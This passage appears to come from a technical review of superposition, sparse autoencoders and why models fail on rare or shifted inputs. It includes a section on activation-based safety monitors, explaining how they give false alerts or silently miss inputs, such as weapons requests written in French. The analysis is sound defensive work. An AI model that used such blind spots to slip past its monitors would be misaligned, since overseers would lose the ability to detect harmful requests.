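The geometry-adaptive method removed 58–96% of the change in GPT-2 Small, but only 4–42% in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it removed about 8% on the hallucination prompts. SAEBoost helped in four of the six cases and made the other two slightly worse. Retraining an SAE from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new text made the result worse in three cases. All these figures come from shifted text, so they include error that the SAEs would also make on ordinary text.

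The rotation seems to be the less important step. Lim and colleagues tested each step separately on GPT-2 Small, using a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. They scored the dictionary by how much the model's prediction weakened when they removed the features ranked as most important. The original dictionary scored 0.74. Rotation alone lowered the score to 0.44, even though the dictionary then matched the new main directions. Regression alone raised it to 0.85, and the two together raised it to 0.96, so poor alignment with the main directions is only part of the problem.

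Because the encoder stays the same, every latent has the same value on each input as before. The method can't activate a latent that wrongly stays at zero, and it doesn't add latents for missing concepts. Lim and colleagues also point out that changing a latent's direction may change its meaning. In one example where GPT-2 Small should predict "American", the three highest-ranked latents together lowered the scores of nationality words relative to other words before the correction and raised them afterwards.

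### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A large reconstruction error could warn users that an SAE is unreliable on an input. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They used SAE latents to adjust CLIP's activations in a way that often improves image classification. They trained one SAE on three image collections and applied it to six others, skipping the adjustment whenever the reconstruction error was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the training images from two of the collections had errors above it.

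The table shows classification accuracy for four of the six new collections.

| Images | No adjustment | Every image adjusted | Adjusted only below the threshold | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.09% |
| Scenes | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 6.97% |
| Food | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.70% | 0.89% |
| Satellite images | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.52% |

The alarm prevented serious harm on aircraft and scene images. On food images, it blocked 99% of adjustments, even though adjusting every image would have helped slightly. On satellite images, it allowed most adjustments, even though adjusting every image lowered accuracy. A stricter threshold allowed adjustments on only 54% of satellite images, but accuracy fell further, to 30.39%. A high reconstruction error shows that an image is unfamiliar to the SAE, but it doesn't reliably show whether using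 the SAE will do harm.

An input can be unfamiliar in practice even when the training data included its domain. One of the three training collections contained bird photographs, but these made up only about 4% of the training images. The SAE's squared error on them was nearly twice the variance of the activations, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. The adjustment lowered accuracy on them by about three percentage points.

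Active latents can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers. They compared each new image's latents with the average latents for the class the classifier predicted, and treated low similarity as a sign that the image was out of distribution. Using several layers worked better than using only the last. Blurred or noisy images, for instance, were easier to distinguish from normal ones in earlier layers.

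With a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, the SAE method missed an average of 26.4% of images from eight unfamiliar collections when the classifier was a vision transformer. The best of seven other methods missed 33.9%. The SAE method missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, but 83.8% of images in a collection of new object classes that closely resemble the familiar ones. For ResNet-50, it missed 30.5% on average, slightly more than the best alternative's 29.3%.

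If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most warnings will be false. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 unfamiliar ones, a detector with these average error rates would flag about 74 of the unfamiliar images and 495 of the ordinary ones. Both teams worked with image models, so the error rates could be quite different for text.

### Safety monitors built on probes and latents

A safety monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alert when it detects, for example, a request for help with a weapon. Developers set the alert threshold using sample data, so it may be too low for inputs that activate more features than the samples did.

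In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 dimensions and random feature directions, interference pushes the readout of an absent feature above 0.5 on about three tokens in ten million when ten features are active, and on about six tokens in a thousand when 40 are active. A monitor that checks every token would go from almost no false alerts to about six in each 1,000-token document. A higher threshold would prevent some of these false alerts but cause some missed detections, so developers need to measure both kinds of error on text with as many active features per token as the text the model will receive in use.

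New combinations of concepts are harder to prepare for, because a monitor can miss them without warning. In the example with three concepts, a test set drawn from the same source as the training data wouldn't have revealed any of the probe's errors. Training on more varied combinations should help in a layer with thousands of dimensions, where a probe has enough weights to cancel many sources of interference. With only two dimensions, no linear probe could read concept 1 while ignoring both of the others.

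Results from Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a probe on raw activations is a better default for a monitor than a probe on SAE latents. Latents can still help developers check what a probe relies on. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, a clue that could easily disappear in another domain. However, they could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running the raw-activation probe on other text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

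A monitor that relies on a single latent is especially fragile if developers trust the latent's label. A latent for weapons could behave like the one for "living room" and stay inactive when a user writes in French. The geometry-adaptive correction wouldn't change this, because it alters only the decoder and the monitor uses the encoder's output. SAEBoost could add a latent for the French wording, but developers would have to retrain the monitor to use it.

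Developers could also send inputs that trigger an unfamiliarity alarm to a slower check, such as a second model that reads the text itself. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they would check one in 20 ordinary inputs twice. Unfamiliar inputs that the alarm misses would not get the second check, and in the image tests these were often the ones that most resembled familiar data.

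## Other reasons models fail on rare concepts and specialised domains

Even when the model itself fails in a new domain, and not just a probe or sparse autoencoder, the cause may not be interference between overlapping features. Suppose a language model gets 40% of questions about maritime liens wrong. Few people ask about them, so these errors barely affect its average score, but a shipping lawyer would see them every day. Average error rises whenever a concept with a high error rate becomes common, whatever the cause of the errors, so a drop in performance on specialised text is weak evidence for interference.

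### Concepts the model never learned well

The simplest rival explanation is that the model saw too few examples of a rare concept to learn it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for its frequency there. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works).

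For 16 models without a mixture-of-experts design, they fitted the formula

score = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency explained another 18%. The fitted values are 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so making a model ten times larger helps as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the literature on a topic.

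Smith and colleagues motivate this formula with superposition. In their account, a model recalls a concept when the concept's signal exceeds the noise from overlapping concepts. The signal grows with the concept's frequency in training, and the noise shrinks as the model grows. They assume that signal strength, the number of usable dimensions and concept frequency each follow a power law, and they acknowledge that their data can't test these assumptions separately. The data are consistent with the formula but don't rule out others. A model with more room for facts and more practice on common ones could produce the same curve without any interference between concepts.

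The noise level in the fitted formula also depends only on model size, and the formula has no term for other features active on the same input. Each prompt named one topic and contained little else, so an unusually high number of active features is unlikely to explain the low scores on rare topics.

These are among the few recent comparisons of language models across specialised topics, and none of them measured feature co-occurrence. O'Neill and colleagues compared how well two kinds of SAE reconstructed a model's activations on medical text, but that doesn't show whether features active together caused any wrong answers.

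Controlled training experiments support the idea that how often a model sees a fact affects whether it learns it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters whose training data contained invented facts at chosen rates. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact to the training data generally helped a model learn it, and removing them generally made the fact harder to learn, but there were exceptions in both cases.

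How often a fact appears in training only partly determines whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost during training. The model forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. When a fact first appears and the different ways a text can refer to its subject may also matter.

### Under-training that looks like superposition

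Rare features that a network has only partly learned can look as if they are in superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports this effect in a toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions. It affected about 8% of the features when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. The effect went away with longer training.

The audit scores each feature by how much its direction overlaps with the others. For directions of length one, the score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps, including the direction's overlap with itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. The audit counts scores between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposition. Twenty random directions in 20 dimensions would each score about 0.5, so a feature that has hardly moved from its random starting point can get the same score as one that shares its dimension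 with another.

Features can also score low when the network has kept them. With 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, the network reconstructed its inputs well even though every feature scored about 0.08, which would ordinarily suggest that it had dropped them all. The features' vectors were also longer than those of cleanly stored features.

Rare features in a large model could overlap because the model has too few dimensions or because it hasn't been trained on them enough. More training on the same data would separate their directions only in the second case. Measuring overlap at a single point in training can't distinguish the two causes.

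### A limited memory for facts

A model may also forget facts it has seen often enough, because its weights can hold only so much. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a limit from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how much error a given amount of compression must cause. They consider N possible questions, each with one of K equally likely answers. A learner sees M of the answers and stores what it can in B bits. Its average error E over all the questions satisfies

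E ≥ (M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

where δ(r) is the lowest possible error when each fact gets r bits. The first term covers facts the learner saw but stored imperfectly, and the second covers questions it can only guess at.

A fact with ten possible answers takes about 3.3 bits to store perfectly, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. If the learner spreads the same 160 bits over 500 facts, it must get at least 65% of them wrong. A learner that stored 48 facts and ignored the rest would still get those 48 right, so seeing more facts doesn't have to make a good learner worse.

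Wang and colleagues then taught language models invented facts that linked random names to digits. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights whose size depends on a number called its rank. The table shows Qwen3-8B's error rate on facts from its training. Guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
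| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Each fact appeared in two sentences, and training went through them ten times, so each fact got 20 exposures regardless of the total number of facts. Too little exposure therefore can't explain the rising error. Larger adapters could handle more facts, as expected if storage were the limit.

A fixed storage limit doesn't explain all of the error, though. By the formula for δ, an error of 38.2% on 8,192 facts requires at least 9,400 bits of stored information. If the rank-16 adapter had spread the same amount of information evenly over 28,672 facts, its error could have been as low as 65%, but it was 86%. So the adapter stored less usable information when it had more facts to learn. Facts may have disrupted one another during training, or the training settings may have been poorly suited to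 the larger task.

The model also benefited much less than an ideal learner would when questions shared underlying facts. When ten questions depended on each fact, it got 56% of 28,672 questions wrong, compared with 87% when every answer was independent. But those questions depended on only 2,868 facts, and the model got just 8% wrong on 2,048 independent facts.

Storage and interference aren't fully separate explanations, because overlapping directions may be one of the ways a finite memory loses information. But storage depends on how many facts the weights must hold in total, while the interference discussed here depends on how many features are active together. Running a frozen model on a legal archive could increase the number of features active together without adding to what the model has stored.

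### Learned associations and contaminated neurons

A model can learn a concept well but rely on the wrong evidence for it. In a spurious correlation, a feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, full stops distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones in Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that CLIP recognises common objects less reliably in unusual company. They measured how strongly two concepts go together in its training captions by their pointwise mutual information:

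PMI(A, B) = log [ p(A and B) / (p(A) p(B)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how often two concepts occur together, corrected for how common each one is. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they occur together less often. Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs of concepts and used CLIP to identify one object in each image. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into real photographs produced a gap of 10 points.

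This pattern could come from interference between the two objects, since CLIP compresses each image into one vector, or from a learned association between them. By Bayes' rule, log p(A given B) equals log p(A) plus the PMI, so a classifier that treats the second object as evidence about the first will shift the first object's log-probability by exactly the PMI, even if the two objects' directions are at right angles. The gap was nearly as large in the biggest CLIP model tested as in the smallest (13.4 points against 14.8), although a lack of room should matter less in a bigger model.

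*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network can learn irrelevant features even without spurious correlations or a shortage of dimensions. The theory covers a two-layer ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes. Some "core" features determine the class, "background" features are unrelated to it, and all the features are at right angles to each other. Once a neuron responds mainly to one class, the background features in that class's inputs keep pushing its weights in the same direction, so the network learns them too. Inputs from the other class would cancel this push, but they leave the neuron inactive and so don't change its weights. In a linear network, the push does cancel.

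For example, suppose the core signal is 0.6 and the background is 0.5. A neuron for the correct class adds them and outputs 1.1, while a neuron for the other class computes 0.5 − 0.6, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the background changes to −0.7, both neurons output zero and the network cannot tell the classes apart. If the background rises to 2, they output 2.6 and 1.4, and the correct class still wins. So in this simple version, the network tolerates a stronger background feature. The harm in Zhang and colleagues' theorem comes from background features that change sign, which is a different shift from rare concepts becoming common.

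Zhang and colleagues also trained new image networks to copy the internal representations of models such as CLIP. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar images, but on five ImageNet-based test collections they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Spurious correlations in the copied representations should have affected the copies and the originals about equally, so they can't easily explain the difference. Contamination could explain it, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

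Later theory helps show how interference relates to these other explanations. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that a rule depending on few features carries over to new data if the new data sufficiently resemble the training data on those features, even if all other features change. A readout in superposition breaks this condition because a rule meant to use one feature also responds to every feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's. However, removing all overlap wouldn't guarantee success. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, found that having the correct features is necessary but not sufficient, since many rules can fit the same training data and disagree outside it.

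### Output biases fitted to training frequencies

Sometimes the representation is fine and only the final decision is wrong. Suppose a classifier reads medical reports and has to decide between a common disease and a rare one that made up 1% of its training cases. For one report, it gives the rare disease a probability of 20% and therefore chooses the common one. Half the patients at a specialist clinic have the rare disease. Bayes' rule corrects the output by multiplying each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one:

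- rare disease: 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.01 = 10
- common disease: 0.80 × 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 0.40

Dividing by the total gives the rare disease a probability of about 96%. The report contained strong evidence for the disease all along, but not enough to outweigh odds of 99 to 1 against it.

The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose the classifier's evidence is normally distributed for each disease, with averages three standard deviations apart. With a decision threshold fitted to the disease frequencies in training, the classifier misses 51% of cases of the rare disease, but its overall error is only 0.6% because that disease is so rare. At the clinic, the same threshold gives an error of 26%. Moving the threshold to suit the new frequencies lowers the error to 7% without changing the representation. A researcher who saw only the rise from 0.6% to 26% could easily blame the network's features.

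The clinic can estimate the new frequencies without labelled reports. This classifier detects 48.7% of rare cases and gives false alarms on 0.1% of common ones. If it labels 24.4% of the clinic's reports as rare, the true share must be about 50%.

This correction assumes that reports about a given disease look the same in both places. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a change in class frequencies from a change in the inputs within each class. Interference from a density shift involves the second kind of change, because the specialist reports would activate more features for the same disease.

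Restoring accuracy by adjusting the bias doesn't rule out interference, because a higher threshold also removes most false activations on inputs with many active features. Researchers could distinguish interference from a bias that only reflects class frequencies by sorting inputs by how many features are active. A class-frequency bias needs the same correction on every input, while interference needs a larger one on inputs with many active features.

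Language models can partly correct this bias from context, because a few paragraphs of a contract are enough to make legal terms more likely in the text that follows. Classifiers and probes with a fixed threshold don't make this correction.

### What adaptation repairs and what it displaces

Developers often fine-tune a model on text from a domain where it performs poorly. Improvement afterwards is consistent with every explanation for the poor performance, because fine-tuning can add missing facts, weaken misleading associations, adjust biases and rearrange overlapping directions. The details of how the model improves are better evidence of the cause.

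Fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat a fact without teaching it to use that fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models trained on repeated statements of a fact could recall it, but often gave only approximately correct answers when they had to apply it or combine it with something else. Training on varied prompts about the same fact worked better. This suggests that a model can learn a specialised concept poorly even after many exposures.

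A repair can also work mainly on one type of image. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar pairings fell from 10 points to 1 on new photographs of that type. On their generated images, this training did hardly any better than fine-tuning on unedited photographs. If the training had removed a general conflict between the features, it should have helped on both types of image.

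Fine-tuning also damages abilities outside the domain. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) describes a sharp decline in general capabilities as models gain expertise in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, attribute this to interference. They start from the formula that splits the loss by how many features are active. Narrow training data make some features frequent and almost always active together, so inputs with many active features come to dominate the loss. A model that lacks room can then merge features that always occur together.

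Merging two features does little harm on the specialised text, where both are present. On general text, where one may appear alone, the model reads both at half strength, as in the earlier example of two features stored in the same direction, and the false signal can change the next word. In this account, fine-tuning handles the density shift in the new domain by merging features, which creates a combination shift for all the old text.

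Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data should help, but it can't easily protect the rarest features. Developers would need about three million examples for a 95% chance of including a feature that occurs in one example in a million. Chen and colleagues propose a training penalty that limits how far activations drift towards competing words. Across 14 tasks and three model families, the penalty preserved general abilities better than representative methods from other categories. This result doesn't confirm that merged features caused the damage, since limiting drift should also help if the damage had another cause.

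Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) examined features directly during continued training and found a different main cause. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* distinguishes three ways a feature can deteriorate: its direction can rotate towards others (overlap) or become shorter (fading), or later layers can keep reading the old direction after it has moved (misalignment). The team trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn and followed the most important features with a crosscoder, a type of SAE that covers several versions of a model.

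Accuracy on earlier classes fell while overlap stayed roughly stable, and the features' directions faded, meaning they became shorter. Masip and colleagues then built new classifiers from the moved directions, which should have fixed any misalignment. This restored accuracy only on the first pair of classes, so fading was probably the main problem. Overlap was higher when the network had to distinguish all the classes with one output layer. They call these results preliminary because the experiments were small and crosscoder latents don't perfectly match real features.

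In their toy model, the features most at risk are those that are active in the new task but useless for it, because training changes them without any incentive to keep them readable. Features that are absent from the new task get no updates, apart from any weight decay. So fine-tuning on contracts may do less harm to a model's knowledge of birds than to the everyday meanings of words that contracts use in a special sense.

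Forgetting in language models may also leave the features intact. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises work by Kotha and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mainly distorts how a model infers which task to perform, without erasing its ability to perform the task. The training method also matters. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on worked answers to science questions taught it the task faster than reinforcement learning, but disrupted more of its existing circuits.

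### Holding exposure fixed and varying co-occurrence

The explanations make different predictions if a network has seen every concept equally often and only the combinations change.

| Explanation | Effect of a new combination | What should remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Depends on how much the active features overlap | Subtracting the other features' contributions from the activations |
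| Poorly learned concepts | None beyond the error on each concept alone | More varied training on the concept |
| Limited storage | None, unless the combination is itself a fact to remember | More memory or fewer facts |
| Learned association | Errors lean towards what usually accompanied the other concept | Training on varied pairings |
| Feature contamination | Depends on the change in background, even with directions at right angles | Restoring the usual background |
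| Output bias | None if the class frequencies stay the same | No repair needed |

If a model handles each of two concepts correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, it should handle both correctly 81% of the time. Interference would lower this figure for pairs of concepts whose directions overlap harmfully.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found a pattern close to the one without interference. They selected photographs whose objects had never all appeared together in CLIP's training data. Given a caption, CLIP ranked the matching photograph in its top ten about as often as it did for familiar combinations. Its success depended on how common each object was individually in that data.

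This result seems to conflict with the 14-point gap that Qu and Xie measured, but the tests differ. A new combination of three objects can consist of familiar pairs, and a caption that names every object makes the search easier. Qu and Xie's CLIP had to name one object despite the distraction of another. Neither team measured overlap inside the model, so neither result shows whether interference contributed.

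*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to the required experiment for language models. It describes further training that kept the number of sentences about each person the same and changed only which institutions people were paired with. More training with a competing institution increased the model's preference for the wrong answer, and the effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. Co-occurrence therefore matters even when each person appears equally often. But a learned association explains this result at least as well as interference does, because the training itself taught the model the misleading pairing.

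The effects of learned associations and interference are hard to separate because which directions overlap after training depends on which concepts occur together. One way to separate them would be to train several networks from different random starting points on the same invented concepts. Each concept could appear about 1,000 times, so that the networks learn it well, and the pairings could be random, except for some pairs that never occur. Stevinson and colleagues' results suggest that networks trained on such unstructured data would arrange their features differently from one another. If learned associations cause the errors on the missing pairs, all the networks should fail on mostly the same pairs. If interference causes the errors, each network should fail on the pairs whose concepts overlap most in its own activations.

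No one appears to have run this test on a language model or in a specialised domain. The Manhattan transformer provides direct evidence that overlap can contribute to errors, but in Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, overlap barely helped predict individual mistakes. For failures to recall facts about rare topics, insufficient learning and limited storage are currently better supported explanations than interference between active features, because researchers have directly varied how often models see a fact and how many facts they are trained on. Interference remains a plausible cause of errors when a text combines many familiar concepts and the model answers correctly about each one alone.
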